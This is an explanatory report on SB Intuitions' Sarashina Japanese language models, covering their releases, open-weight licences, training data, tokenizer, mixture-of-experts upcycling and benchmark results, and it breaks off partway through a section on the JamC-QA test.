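# SB Intuitions' Sarashina language models: releases, open weights and reception

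## What has SB Intuitions released, and what may people do with it?

Sarashina is a series of large language models for Japanese, developed by SB Intuitions, a company in Tokyo. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how writing tends to continue, which enables it to answer questions, summarise or translate. According to SB Intuitions' *Company Information*, the company was established on 27 March 2023, took its present name that August and is wholly owned by SoftBank Corp., one of Japan's large mobile carriers.

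SoftBank and SB Intuitions often describe Sarashina as "homegrown", which reflects a technical choice. SB Intuitions trains its language models from scratch, starting from random values rather than from another developer's model. Other Japanese developers have preferred continual pretraining, in which they take an existing model, often a foreign one, and train it further on Japanese text. When SB Intuitions (2024) published its first models, it compared them with rivals of both kinds.

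Hironobu Tamba (丹波廣寅) was president and chief executive of SB Intuitions until 19 February 2026. The company's *Announcement of Change in Representative Director* (2026) attributes the resignation to Tamba's expanded role at SoftBank Corp. Yoshihisa Ijiri, until then chief research officer, took over the next day. Ijiri's background is in image recognition, first at the electronics maker Omron and from 2021 at Line, now LY Corporation. Two months after the resignation, SoftBank (2026) quoted Tamba, now a senior vice president at the parent company, on its plans to sell Sarashina as a cloud service.

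The name Sarashina comes from the *Sarashina Diary*, a noblewoman's memoir from Japan's Heian period (794–1185). SB Intuitions chose it because the diary contains the first known mention of Takeshiba, the part of Tokyo where the company has its offices. The company also meant the name to express its hope that people around the world will use models from Japan. In June 2025 it added a logo that recalls the *sensu*, a folding fan from the same period (SB Intuitions, 2025).

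### The downloadable language models

SB Intuitions publishes its models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Most of the model names include a rounded count of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so "70B" means about 70 billion. Hugging Face lists Sarashina2-13B with 14 billion. All the models in the table have open weights, which means that anyone may download the parameters. The term doesn't specify what the licence allows or whether the developer publishes the training data.

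The table also separates base models from instruction-tuned models. A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests.

| Date | Models | Type | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2024 | Sarashina1: 7B, 13B, 65B | Base | Unconfirmed |
| 14 June 2024 | Sarashina2: 7B, 13B | Base | MIT |
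| 7 August 2024 | Sarashina2-70B | Base | MIT |
| 8 November 2024 | Sarashina2-8x70B | Base | Sarashina NonCommercial |
| December 2024 | Sarashina2.1-1B | Base | Sarashina NonCommercial |
| March 2025 | Sarashina2.2: 0.5B, 1B, 3B | Base and instruction-tuned | MIT (0.5B unconfirmed) |

The evidence for the licence column is best for the two non-commercial models, *Sarashina2-8x70B* and *Sarashina2.1-1B*, because SB Intuitions names the licence on their model cards (the description pages that accompany a download). The company's card for *Sarashina2.2-3B* also lists the MIT licence. For the 1B model of that generation, the MIT label comes from a copy of the card published by a vendor, PromptLayer's *sarashina2.2-1b*. For the instruction-tuned 3B model, it comes from a copy at Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer.

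The Sarashina2 entries also rely on outside listings. labindex's *SB Intuitions*, a page in a directory of AI laboratories, lists all three ordinary Sarashina2 models under the MIT licence, and a catalogue page from the hosting firm Featherless AI, *sbintuitions/sarashina2-70b* (2024), gives the same licence for the largest. Sarashina1's original licence is unclear. SB Intuitions' own list on Hugging Face, *Sarashina*, gives sizes and dates but no licences. The non-commercial licence is dated 8 November 2024, so it cannot have been the original licence of models from June. Anyone who wants to build on Sarashina1 should read the licence file first.

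SB Intuitions aimed its 2024 releases at researchers. It published Sarashina1 alongside its stronger successor, Sarashina2, so that others could study the effects of their different training conditions. The company reported that Sarashina2 outperformed rivals of similar size on five Japanese benchmarks. It also warned that it did not envisage offering these base models as a working service. Nine months later, it released the first Sarashina models that could take requests straight after download, all of them small. It lists instruction-tuned versions of Sarashina2.2 at all three sizes, each still numbered version 0.1.

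### The largest model and its several sizes

In its announcements, SB Intuitions gives the size of a single model, Sarashina2-8x70B, as "400 billion", "460 billion" and "465B" parameters. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one) passes through only a few of several parallel blocks, called experts. SB Intuitions made it from Sarashina2-70B by sparse upcycling, which means copying blocks of the trained model into eight experts and then training further.

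In its press release of 8 November 2024, SB Intuitions (2024) rounded the size of the 8x70B model down to 400 billion parameters. On the model card, SB Intuitions put it at "over 450 billion", next to Hugging Face's own count of 465 billion. A year later, SoftBank (2025) referred to "the 460-billion-parameter homegrown LLM 'Sarashina'", without the rest of the name. SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* says that model was completed in fiscal 2024, the year to March 2025. SoftBank does not explicitly identify it as the 8x70B model, but the date and size fit, and no other model on the company's list is a close match.

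SB Intuitions announced in June 2024 that it would develop a 390-billion-parameter model by the end of the fiscal year. Tamba's slides from 11 November 2024, *SB Intuitionsにおける開発動向及び国産LLMの必要性* (丹波, 2024), still scheduled it for March 2025 and described the work as going smoothly, three days after the release of the larger MoE model. No 390-billion-parameter model appears on the company's list. The MoE model most likely took its place, although the company has not explained the connection.

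### Models for images, speech and search

Several offshoots adapt the language models to other tasks. Sarashina2-Vision, which comes in 8B and 14B versions, handles images. The later *Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B* combines the instruction-tuned 3B model with SigLIP, an existing image encoder, and answers questions about pictures and documents. *Sarashina2.2-TTS* turns Japanese and English text into speech and can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording. Two embedding models are for search. They convert each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, so a computer can use one text to find others like it.

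A model built on a Sarashina base model can have a stricter licence than the base model. SB Intuitions' Sarashina-Embedding-v2-1B is licensed for non-commercial use only, although it is built on Sarashina2.2-1B, which has an MIT licence. The earlier Sarashina-Embedding-v1-1B is also non-commercial, as is the model it is built on, Sarashina2.1-1B. Sarashina2.2-TTS is non-commercial too. The MIT licence allows anyone to put stricter terms on what they add, and SB Intuitions owns the base model in any case. A developer who checks only the base model's licence could wrongly assume that commercial use is allowed.

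### The two licences compared

The MIT licence, which many software projects use, is a few short paragraphs long. It lets anyone use, change, pass on and sell the material, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. SB Intuitions' *Sarashina Model NonCommercial License Agreement* (2024) has twelve articles and incorporates a separate policy on prohibited activities.

Commercial use is the main difference. Article 2 prohibits any use of the model "for commercial purpose (except for research and study purpose)". The exception seems to let a company's laboratory study a model even if profit is the distant aim. But the agreement defines neither "commercial purpose" nor "research", so it is unclear whether a firm could pilot a product with a few customers. The ban also mentions only "the Model", while the opening words of the same article cover derived models as well, so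 someone might argue that a modified version escapes the ban. A business would take a risk by relying on that argument, since making a modified version for sale is already a commercial use of the original.

The MIT licence lets developers give a modified model any name, but Article 3 of the Sarashina licence requires the name of any model passed on, modified or not, to begin with "Sarashina". Developers must also give the recipient a copy of the agreement and keep a fixed attribution notice in the licence file. A product that includes the model must show "Built with Sarashina" in its documents, interface or website. One developer, with the username Aratako, has posted a derived model on Hugging Face with the notice and the full agreement attached.

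SB Intuitions claims no rights in the text that a model produces and accepts that it belongs to the user, who is responsible for it. The agreement states that output is not a derivative model, but its definition of a derivative model includes any other machine learning model that someone has "trained, tuned, or improved by using Output Data". A user who trains a model on this output therefore brings it under the Sarashina licence, even if another company originally developed the model. If the user then distributes the model, its name must start with "Sarashina". The MIT licence has no comparable rule.

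SB Intuitions may revise the Sarashina licence at any time and for any reason by replacing the text on the sites where it posts the models. Users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model and anything they have derived from it. The licence ends if the user files a lawsuit "against any party in connection with the Model or Derivative Models", which is broad enough to cover a suit against another user as well as SB Intuitions. The company may also end it over a breach of any term, after which the user must delete the model and all derivatives. The MIT licence has no clause for revision or termination, so a developer can count on being able to keep using a copy they already have.

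Both licences provide the model as is, without warranty. Only the Sarashina licence requires users to compensate the company for losses and legal fees that arise from their use. It also requires them to follow export controls and to declare that they have no ties to organised crime, a standard clause in Japanese contracts. Disputes go to the Tokyo District Court.

### What a start-up could do

For example, a start-up that wants to sell a chatbot for questions about insurance policies may download Sarashina2.2-3B, train it on its own examples, and charge customers for the result. It may choose its own brand name, keep the modified parameters secret, and use the output to train other models. If it gives customers copies of the model, it must include the MIT notice. Sarashina2.2-3B is a base model, so the start-up could save some work by starting from the instruction-tuned version instead.

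With Sarashina2-8x70B, the same company may run tests, compare the model with others and publish its findings, if it has the 16 high-end graphics processors the model needs. It may also train a version on insurance questions for research and post it online as, say, "Sarashina-Insurance", with the agreement attached. It may not use either model to run a paid chatbot.

Suppose the company then uses the large model to write sample answers to insurance questions, and trains the 3B model on them for sale. The company owns the answers, but training on them makes the previously unrestricted 3B model a derivative under the non-commercial licence. Generating the answers for a product was arguably already a breach. The company would have to ask for permission. On the model cards for the speech model and the first embedding model, SB Intuitions invites commercial users to get in touch, so separate terms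 may be available, at least for those models.

### From downloads to paid access

Since 2025, SB Intuitions has sought commercial customers for models that it runs itself. SoftBank's *Sovereign AI as a Growth Driver* (2025) explains that a very large model is costly and slow in everyday business use, so the company uses it as a "teacher" and develops a lighter "student" from its knowledge, a technique known as distillation. Most customers will use the student, which is called Sarashina mini. SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. to Build the World's Largest AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025) puts it at 70 billion parameters, more than twenty times the size of the largest Sarashina2.2 language model.

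About 20,000 SoftBank employees took part in trials of Sarashina mini from June 2025. On 28 November 2025, SoftBank and SB Intuitions opened the model to business customers through the Sarashina API, which lets customers' software send text to the model and receive replies. SoftBank said the API can generate text, for tasks such as drafting minutes or helping with programming, and produce embeddings for search. An early public-sector use followed in March 2026, when SoftBank used the API in a project to expand the database of G-Biz Portal, the Digital Agency's website for businesses. SB Intuitions' *"Sarashina" Utilized to Support Database Expansion for "G-Biz Portal"* (2026) describes the company as a technical collaborator.

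In April 2026 SoftBank announced that it would offer Sarashina on Cloud PF Type A, a cloud service that it runs in its own Japanese data centres with technology from the American company Oracle. SoftBank sells this as a "sovereign" cloud, meaning that SoftBank keeps control of the data and the operation in Japan. The service is meant for companies and local governments with confidential material. SoftBank announced the start of the Sarashina services in eastern Japan on 30 June, with western Japan to follow in October, according to the trade news site クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供* (2026).

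Customers of these services receive the model's answers but not its parameters. Their contract determines what they may do, and the licences above do not apply. They need no hardware of their own to run the model, and they can use a 70-billion-parameter Sarashina that follows instructions, unlike the downloadable Sarashina2-70B.

### Sarashina3

On 13 October 2026 SB Intuitions opened a free trial version of its service to the public, this time with a third generation of models. Anyone with a Google account can log in without applying, and can either chat and translate on the website or call six models through the API. The report by 林 (2026), in *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも*, for the Japanese news site ITmedia, lists them with their uses:

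| Model | Use |
|---|---|
| Sarashina3 mini | Writing and conversation |
| Sarashina3 nano | Simple tasks in large numbers, at speed |
| Sarashina3 embedding | Searching documents, including to supply a model with material for its answer |
| Sarashina3 rerank | Making search results more accurate |
| Sarashina3 guard | Judging whether an input text is safe |
| Sarashina3 translate | Translation between Japanese and English |

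These releases are more a set of components for building products than a range of chatbots. The insurance start-up could use the embedding model to find passages in its policy documents, the rerank model to put the most relevant ones first, and Sarashina3 mini to write the reply. The guard model could screen what customers type.

However, it should not send real customer files through the trial, because SB Intuitions reserves the right to use trial users' data to improve quality. In this respect, the trial is very different from the sovereign cloud. SB Intuitions also limits the number of requests in a given period and has not decided when the trial will end.

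The third generation predates the trial, but it is unclear by how much. In a July 2026 notice for a company networking event, hosted on a University of Tsukuba website, SB Intuitions (2026) told prospective interns and research partners that it had recently released the Sarashina3 series. This is the earliest mention found, and it gives no launch date. Neither the notice nor 林's report gives a parameter count for any of the six models, so the new mini model can't be assumed to have the 70 billion parameters of the earlier Sarashina mini, despite the similar name. Neither source mentions a download, so it is also unclear whether any Sarashina3 weights are open and, if so, under which licence.

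## How were the models trained, and on what data?

SB Intuitions has published short descriptions of its training data but not the data itself. The most detailed is the *Sarashina2-70B* model card, which covers all three ordinary Sarashina2 models. The company trained each model on 2.1 trillion tokens, regardless of size.

### The text behind Sarashina2

The Japanese text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Raw web text is full of menus, advertising and duplicates, so SB Intuitions cleaned it with two publicly available tools. CCNet, which Facebook researchers developed, removes repeated paragraphs, identifies each page's language and scores how closely the writing resembles Wikipedia, so that developers can discard low-scoring pages. HojiChar is a software library that chains together small filters, many of them for Japanese, such as one that drops pages with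 too many obscene words or one that masks telephone numbers. About 1 trillion Japanese tokens remained after cleaning. SB Intuitions does not give its settings for either tool, which determine how much text is removed.

In *LLM開発段階における安全性‧セキュリティ対策*, slides for Japan's communications ministry, company researcher Wataoka (2025) later wrote that SB Intuitions blocks illegal websites, excludes adult content, masks personal information and filters out low-quality text, such as long runs of a single character. The slides present these steps partly as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a developer is likely to collect it. They describe the company's general practice and do not link the filters to a particular model.

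SB Intuitions took its English documents from SlimPajama, a public collection that other developers had already cleaned. It removed one part, books3, because of copyright infringement. Books3 is the best-known set of pirated books and contains nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. The remaining data still includes copyrighted material, since most web pages are under copyright too.

These two sources don't obviously add up to 2.1 trillion tokens. SlimPajama's publisher puts the whole collection at 627 billion, so the total with the Japanese text would be about 1.6 trillion. Differences in how tokenizers count make a gap of half a trillion hard to explain. SB Intuitions may have used some text more than once, or added material that the card omits, such as computer code. The company gives no breakdown by language.

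Even less information is available about Sarashina1's training. According to a list of Japanese models on ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, it was trained on 1 trillion tokens of Japanese Common Crawl text. If that is right, the second generation was trained on roughly twice as many tokens and was the first to include English text. SB Intuitions said in June 2024 that it planned to outline the differences in training conditions on its technical blog.

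The company explains why it uses so much Japanese in *日本のヘルスケア分野におけるLLMの現状と課題* (Kakizaki, 2025), a set of slides from its business strategy department. Kakizaki puts the share of Japanese in foreign models' training data at a few per cent, and cites research from the Institute of Science Tokyo and a national research institute on the effects of training on Japanese text. Such training clearly helped with questions about Japan and with translation between Japanese and English, but models could also learn general knowledge, arithmetic and programming from English text. This supports a large Japanese share for some purposes but not for all. Kakizaki's chart of the language shares can't be used to work out Sarashina's own mix, because a note marks it as conceptual.

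Sarashina2 uses the architecture of Llama 2, a model family from the American company Meta. This is compatible with SB Intuitions' claim to have trained the models from scratch, because the company adopted the published layout, such as the way the layers fit together, but trained its own parameters. The 70B model has 80 layers, and the 7B model has 32.

SB Intuitions has not said how long the training took, but it can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the 70B model needed around 9 × 10²³ operations. Kakizaki's slides show a SoftBank computing cluster in operation before the model's release, with about 2,000 Nvidia A100 processors and a peak of 0.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that peak, a common rate, the whole cluster would have taken about five weeks to train the model.

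Outsiders can count the parameters and inspect the tokenizer, but without the training data they cannot verify the company's statements about the amount of Japanese text, the removal of books3 or the masking of personal information. They also cannot search the data for benchmark questions. A model that saw those questions in training may score well without being any better at the task, so the models' test results are weaker evidence of their ability than they would be if outsiders could check.

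### The tokenizer

A model's tokenizer splits text into tokens. Japanese has no spaces between words, so many systems run a separate program to find the word boundaries before splitting the text into tokens. SB Intuitions skips this step, so users can feed in raw sentences.

Its tokenizer uses a unigram language model, which gives each entry in the vocabulary a probability. The tokenizer divides a sentence into the pieces with the highest combined probability. For example, 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis) could be divided into 東京 ("Tokyo") and 都 ("metropolis"), or into 東 ("east") and 京都 ("Kyoto"). If the whole name has no entry of its own, the tokenizer picks the more probable division. If a character is too rare to have an entry, the tokenizer uses the bytes that encode it, usually three for a Japanese character.

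Sarashina2's vocabulary has 102,400 entries, more than three times Llama 2's 32,000. A larger vocabulary lets more common Japanese words and phrases fit into a single token. It also requires two larger tables, one to turn tokens into numbers at the input and one to turn numbers back into tokens at the output. In the 70B model, these tables take up about 1.7 billion parameters, a small share of the total.

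When SB Intuitions opened its Sarashina3 trial in October 2026, it claimed that its tokenizer needed half as many tokens as American models for the same text. 林 reports this in the caption to one of the company's images, without naming the American models or the text. The comparison depends heavily on which models the company chose, because Llama 2's vocabulary contains few Japanese tokens, while several later American models have larger vocabularies than Sarashina2. It is also unclear whether Sarashina3 uses the same tokenizer as Sarashina2, so the claim may not apply to the downloadable models.

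A model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token it reads or writes, so if the claim holds, half the tokens means about half the computing for a model of the same size. Replies arrive sooner, and a document twice as long fits into the context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once. Providers usually charge by the token too, so a reply that takes 1,000 tokens from an American model and 500 from Sarashina would cost half as much from Sarashina at the same price per token. The American model would still be cheaper if its provider charged less than half Sarashina's price per token, so comparing the cost of a typical document is more useful than comparing prices per token.

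### How one 70B model became eight experts

SB Intuitions built the 8x70B model from Sarashina2-70B, which has 80 layers. Each layer has two main parts: an attention block, which gives each token information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. SB Intuitions made multiple copies of the feed-forward block in each layer to create the larger model.

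In sparse upcycling, the developer makes eight copies of the feed-forward block in every layer, which become the experts, and copies the rest of the model, including the attention blocks, only once. Each layer also gets a router, a small network that scores the eight experts for each token. The router starts from random values because the original model has no router to copy. Each token goes only to the experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores.

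At this point the new model behaves exactly like the old one, because all eight experts are identical and it makes no difference which of them the router picks. As training continues, the experts receive different tokens, diverge and, ideally, become good at different things. SB Intuitions used a mix of Japanese and English web text for this stage but does not give the number of tokens. It said in its press release that it expected to publish details later.

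*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025), a research paper by three SB Intuitions employees, lists Sarashina2-8x70B among models with eight experts, two of which process each token.

With that figure, anyone can work out the model's size. The inner width of the feed-forward block is 28,672, according to japawblob, in *sarashina2-70b-32k*, an unofficial copy of the 70B model that lists its configuration. The block consists of three tables of numbers, each 8,192 by 28,672:

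- Feed-forward blocks: 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 × 80 layers = 56.4 billion parameters
- Everything else: 70.1 − 56.4 = 13.7 billion
- Total with eight experts: (8 × 56.4) + 13.7 = about 465 billion
- Active for each token, with two experts: (2 × 56.4) + 13.7 = about 126 billion

The total matches Hugging Face's count. It is much less than the 560 billion parameters implied by "8x70B" because the eight experts share one set of attention blocks.

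At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 930 gigabytes, all of which must be in memory because the next token may go to any expert. Eight processors with 80 gigabytes each hold only 640, so SB Intuitions specifies 16, which also leaves room for the text being processed. Using only two experts per token therefore reduces computing but not memory. Each token uses 27 per cent of the parameters, but still needs about 1.8 times as much computing as in the original 70B model.

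Other developers have since moved to much sparser designs. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Yokota, 2025) gives figures for two Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and Kimi-K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion. Sarashina2-8x70B is smaller than both but needs more than three times as much computing per token as either.

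### Does upcycling pay?

Liew and colleagues published their study in February 2025, three months after the release of the large model. It is listed on labindex as a paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They wanted to know how much an upcycled model gains from its second round of training, and how that gain depends on the first round. They trained ordinary models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on English web text, saved copies at different points, turned the copies into MoE models and trained them further. For comparison, they trained MoE models of the same shape from scratch.

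They measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts unseen text. At a fixed model size, this formula fitted best:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

L is the loss, D₁ the number of tokens in the original training and D₂ the number after upcycling. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. A larger D₁ shrinks the first factor, so the upcycled model starts with a lower loss, but it also makes the exponent on D₂ less negative, so each further token helps less. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a thoroughly trained block are already near their best and so find it hard to specialise, but the researchers have no theoretical explanation for the effect.

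In their later fit, which also accounts for model size, doubling the second round of training (the upcycling) from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.055 if the first round used only 1 billion tokens. If the first round used 2.1 trillion, as for Sarashina2-70B, the loss falls by about 0.042, roughly a quarter less. The model with the longer first round still ends up with the lower loss.

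Liew and colleagues found that a developer without a trained model does better to train the desired model directly than to train an ordinary one and upcycle it. If the developer already has a trained model, upcycling it takes less compute, but only for a short second round of training. They estimate that this advantage ends at about 4 billion tokens for a 1B model, and sooner for larger models. Their formula puts the limit for a 70B model at only 0.4 billion tokens, which is very little for such training.

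This estimate is unfavorable to Sarashina2-8x70B, but it extrapolates far beyond the models tested. The largest MoE model in the study started from a 1B model and had about 7 billion parameters in total. The researchers also tested the effect of D₁ and D₂ on Japanese text and on code, with similar results, but only with a 0.1B model. SB Intuitions had already paid for the 70B model, which it wanted anyway. Outsiders can't use the formula to judge how worthwhile the conversion was, because the company hasn't published the length of the second round of training.

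Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), another group in Japan, also found in *Drop-Upcycling* that upcycled models start well but then learn more slowly than models trained from scratch. Their remedy is to copy the feed-forward block as before, then reset a random half of each expert's inner width to new random values. The reset half differs between experts, so they start out different from one another while keeping part of what the original model had learned. In the group's experiments, this beat both plain upcycling and training from scratch over hundreds of billions of tokens. One of their models, with 5.9 billion active parameters, performed about as well as an ordinary 13B model from the same family with roughly a quarter of the training computation.

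Liew and colleagues had tried something similar, adding noise to the copied weights or altering part of them, and saw no advantage. The two results may not conflict. Liew and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, and the standard settings for their side tests work out to about 2 billion tokens per run. Resetting half of an expert discards knowledge at first, so a short test could easily miss a benefit that appears later. Nakamura and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point, and they published their data, code and training logs.

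SB Intuitions probably used plain copying for Sarashina2-8x70B. Its Hugging Face page links to the original 2022 paper on sparse upcycling, and SB Intuitions mentions no resetting. If so, the large model may have gained less from its second round of training than it could have.

### More text for smaller models

After the 8x70B model, SB Intuitions' open language models became much smaller and were trained on many more tokens. SB Intuitions first trained Sarashina2.1-1B on 10 trillion tokens of Japanese and English web text, nearly five times the total for Sarashina2-70B. A second phase added 1 trillion tokens, mostly Japanese, to improve the model's Japanese.

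SB Intuitions trained Sarashina2.2-3B in three phases. It again began with 10 trillion tokens from the web, this time including code. It then used synthetic data, which is text generated by computer for training, to improve the model's mathematics and programming. Finally, it used a small amount of data to prepare the model for practical tasks. The company gives no token counts for the last two phases.

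| Model | Disclosed training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2-70B | 2.1 trillion | About 30 |
| Sarashina2-7B | 2.1 trillion | About 300 |
| Sarashina2.2-3B | 10 trillion, plus two further phases | Over 3,000 |
| Sarashina2.1-1B | 11 trillion | About 7,800 |

The last figure is based on the 1.41 billion parameters in the published file. The parameter count in the 3B model's name excludes the two vocabulary tables, which make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one.

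Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget. The 70B model is close to that ratio, and the small models were trained on far more tokens per parameter. Training a small model for longer makes sense if many people will run it, because the developer pays for training once but users pay for every reply. By the same rule of thumb as before, the first phase for the 3B model took about a fifth of the computing that went into the 70B model, and the 3B model needs less than a twentieth as much for each token it reads or writes. SB Intuitions reports that the 3B model beats the 70B at mathematics and programming in Japanese, but the company changed both the amount and the kind of data, so the improvement can't be attributed to longer training alone.

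Sarashina2.2 may not be entirely "homegrown", because developers usually produce synthetic data with an existing language model, and SB Intuitions does not name the one it used. If that model was foreign, Sarashina2.2 would still have been trained from scratch in the usual sense, but some of its skill in mathematics and programming would have come from the foreign model.

SB Intuitions plans to add further training phases for specialist models. For a medical version, Kakizaki outlines a base model of 13 or 70 billion parameters, trained on several trillion tokens of general text. It would then be trained on about 10 billion tokens from public medical datasets, followed by about 5 billion tokens of mainly question-and-answer data from hospitals and companies. The company expects to generate some of this last set artificially.

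## How well do the models do in the company's own tests?

SB Intuitions has published scores for most of its downloadable models, largely on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that other Japanese developers also use.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| JCommonsenseQA | Choose among five answers to a common-sense question |
| JEMHopQA | Answer a question that requires combining facts |
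| NIILC | Answer a factual question of the kind an encyclopedia covers |
| AIO | Answer a quiz question |
| JSQuAD | Find the answer in a passage supplied with the question |
| JMMLU | Choose among four answers in one of 56 subjects, from law to astronomy |
| MGSM-ja | Solve a school arithmetic problem told in words |
| JHumanEval | Write a short program from a description in Japanese |
| ELYZA-tasks-100 | Carry out 100 varied instructions |
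| Japanese MT-Bench | Respond to a request and then to a follow-up |

In one JCommonsenseQA question, the model must choose the term for the head of a company from president, teacher, manager, part-timer and subordinate. SB Intuitions maintains a corrected copy of the dataset, with 1,119 validation questions, so that others can reproduce the company's scores. MGSM-ja problems require several steps of calculation. In one, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at two dollars each, and the model must calculate her daily earnings, which are 18 dollars.

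Scores for open questions depend on how strictly the tester marks the answers. *llm-jp-eval* (Han, 植田 et al., 2024) describes a public test suite that gives partial credit on NIILC for characters shared with the correct answer. SB Intuitions doesn't state its marking rule on the model cards, so its NIILC scores may not be comparable with those from other suites.

The two chat tests have no fixed answers. A strong language model marks each reply, out of 5 for ELYZA-tasks-100 and out of 10 for Japanese MT-Bench. Han and colleagues warn that such marks can depend on a reply's length, or on how similar the marking model is to the one under test.

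### The claims of 2024

When it released Sarashina2 in June 2024, SB Intuitions said the models had a higher average score than others of similar size, including foreign models further trained on Japanese, across JCommonsenseQA, JEMHopQA, NIILC, JSQuAD and AIO. The claim applied only to the 7B and 13B models because the 70B model was still in training.

Four of those five benchmarks test factual recall or common sense, and JSQuAD tests reading. None tests mathematics or programming, where Sarashina2 was much weaker. SB Intuitions later reported that the 7B model scored 61.4 per cent on NIILC but only 8.4 on the mathematics benchmark MGSM-ja. The average was therefore a reasonable measure of the models' knowledge but a poor indicator of their ability to calculate.

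In November 2024, SB Intuitions announced that Sarashina2-8x70B had performed best in several of its Japanese tests, but gave no figures. The earliest figures found are from March 2025, on JamC-QA, a test of knowledge about Japan that the company wrote. Sarashina2-8x70B scored 68.8 per cent and the 70B model it was built from scored 68.1, a difference of about seven questions out of 1,045. The gain is very small for a model that needs about 1.8 times as much computing per token. However, JamC-QA mainly tests recall, so the larger model may have improved more at other tasks.

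The small Sarashina2.1-1B followed in December 2024. On its model card, SB Intuitions compared it with Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and llm-jp-3, from a Japanese research consortium. Both averages in the table cover six tests, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | JCommonsenseQA | AIO | NIILC | JSQuAD | Japanese average | English average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2.1-1B | 64.7 | 54.7 | 48.8 | 81.3 | 58.3 | 56.0 |
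| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 74.2 | 39.6 | 60.8 |
| llm-jp-3-3.7B | 58.4 | 54.1 | 49.6 | 77.0 | 54.2 | 56.7 |

Sarashina did far better than Qwen on Japanese quiz questions but clearly worse on common sense. This fits the research Kakizaki cites, in which Japanese text helped more with questions about Japan than with general knowledge. Sarashina also had a higher average score in Japanese than llm-jp-3-3.7B, a model more than twice its size.

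### Sarashina2.2: better at mathematics than at facts

For the base models of March 2025, SB Intuitions gives only its own earlier models as a comparison (in per cent):

| Benchmark | Sarashina2.2-3B | Sarashina2.2-1B | Sarashina2.2-0.5B | Sarashina2-70B | Sarashina2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM-ja (mathematics) | 63.6 | 39.6 | 21.6 | 54.0 | 8.4 |
| JHumanEval (programming) | 39.0 | 20.7 | 15.2 | 22.0 | 12.8 |
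| NIILC (facts) | 63.0 | 47.2 | 33.9 | 65.4 | 61.4 |
| JMMLU (school and academic subjects) | 52.7 | 38.2 | 28.8 | 62.7 | 42.5 |

The 3B model beats the 70B at mathematics and programming, which SB Intuitions targeted with synthetic training data. It still trails the 70B slightly on NIILC and by ten points on JMMLU. A small model can store fewer facts, and training on arithmetic doesn't supply them. The smallest model scores 28.8 on JMMLU, barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

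The 3B may therefore be better than the 70B for extracting figures from a document and calculating with them. The 70B is the safer choice for questions about Japanese history when there is no document to consult.

For the instruction-tuned versions, the company did include outside rivals. This selection comes from SB Intuitions' *sbintuitions/sarashina2.2-0.5b-instruct-v0.1*, the model card for the smallest of them:

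| Model | ELYZA-tasks-100 | Japanese MT-Bench | English MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2.2-0.5B | 2.38 | 4.55 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.53 | 2.95 | 4.98 |
| Sarashina2.2-1B | 2.88 | 5.09 | 6.46 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.28 | 4.06 | 6.99 |
| TinySwallow-1.5B | 2.81 | 5.24 | 6.31 |
| Sarashina2.2-3B | 3.75 | 6.51 | 7.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.99 | 5.68 | 7.88 |
| Gemma 2 2B (Japanese version) | 3.02 | 5.19 | 7.56 |

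The 1B model scores about a point higher than Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese MT-Bench and half a point lower on the English version. It also scores slightly lower in Japanese than TinySwallow, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The 3B model scores higher than every other model on the model card in Japanese and comes within 0.2 points of Qwen2.5-3B in English.

The smallest models compared differ in size, although both are labelled 0.5B. Hugging Face lists Sarashina2.2-0.5B with 0.8 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-0.5B has about half a billion. SB Intuitions doesn't name the model that marked the replies, so nobody can check whether the marks were biased towards a particular style.

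All of these comparisons are too old to be a good guide to choosing a model now. In February 2026, the Swallow Project, which develops Japanese models, added Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Swallow models based on Qwen3 and GPT-OSS to its public leaderboard. None of these models existed when SB Intuitions tested Sarashina2.2.

SB Intuitions appears to have published no benchmark scores for Sarashina3, its current generation, and so no comparison with current foreign models. In its July 2026 notice, the company made a general claim that its models perform strongly in understanding and writing Japanese, but it cited no test results.

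### JamC-QA, a test about Japan

*JamC-QA* (岡, 柴田 and 吉田, 2025) explains why three SB Intuitions researchers wrote a new test. Foreign models trained on very little Japanese were matching Japanese models on JCommonsenseQA. JMMLU didn't distinguish them any better, because 52 of its 56 subjects are translated from an English test and the strongest models already did about equally well on the four written in Japan.

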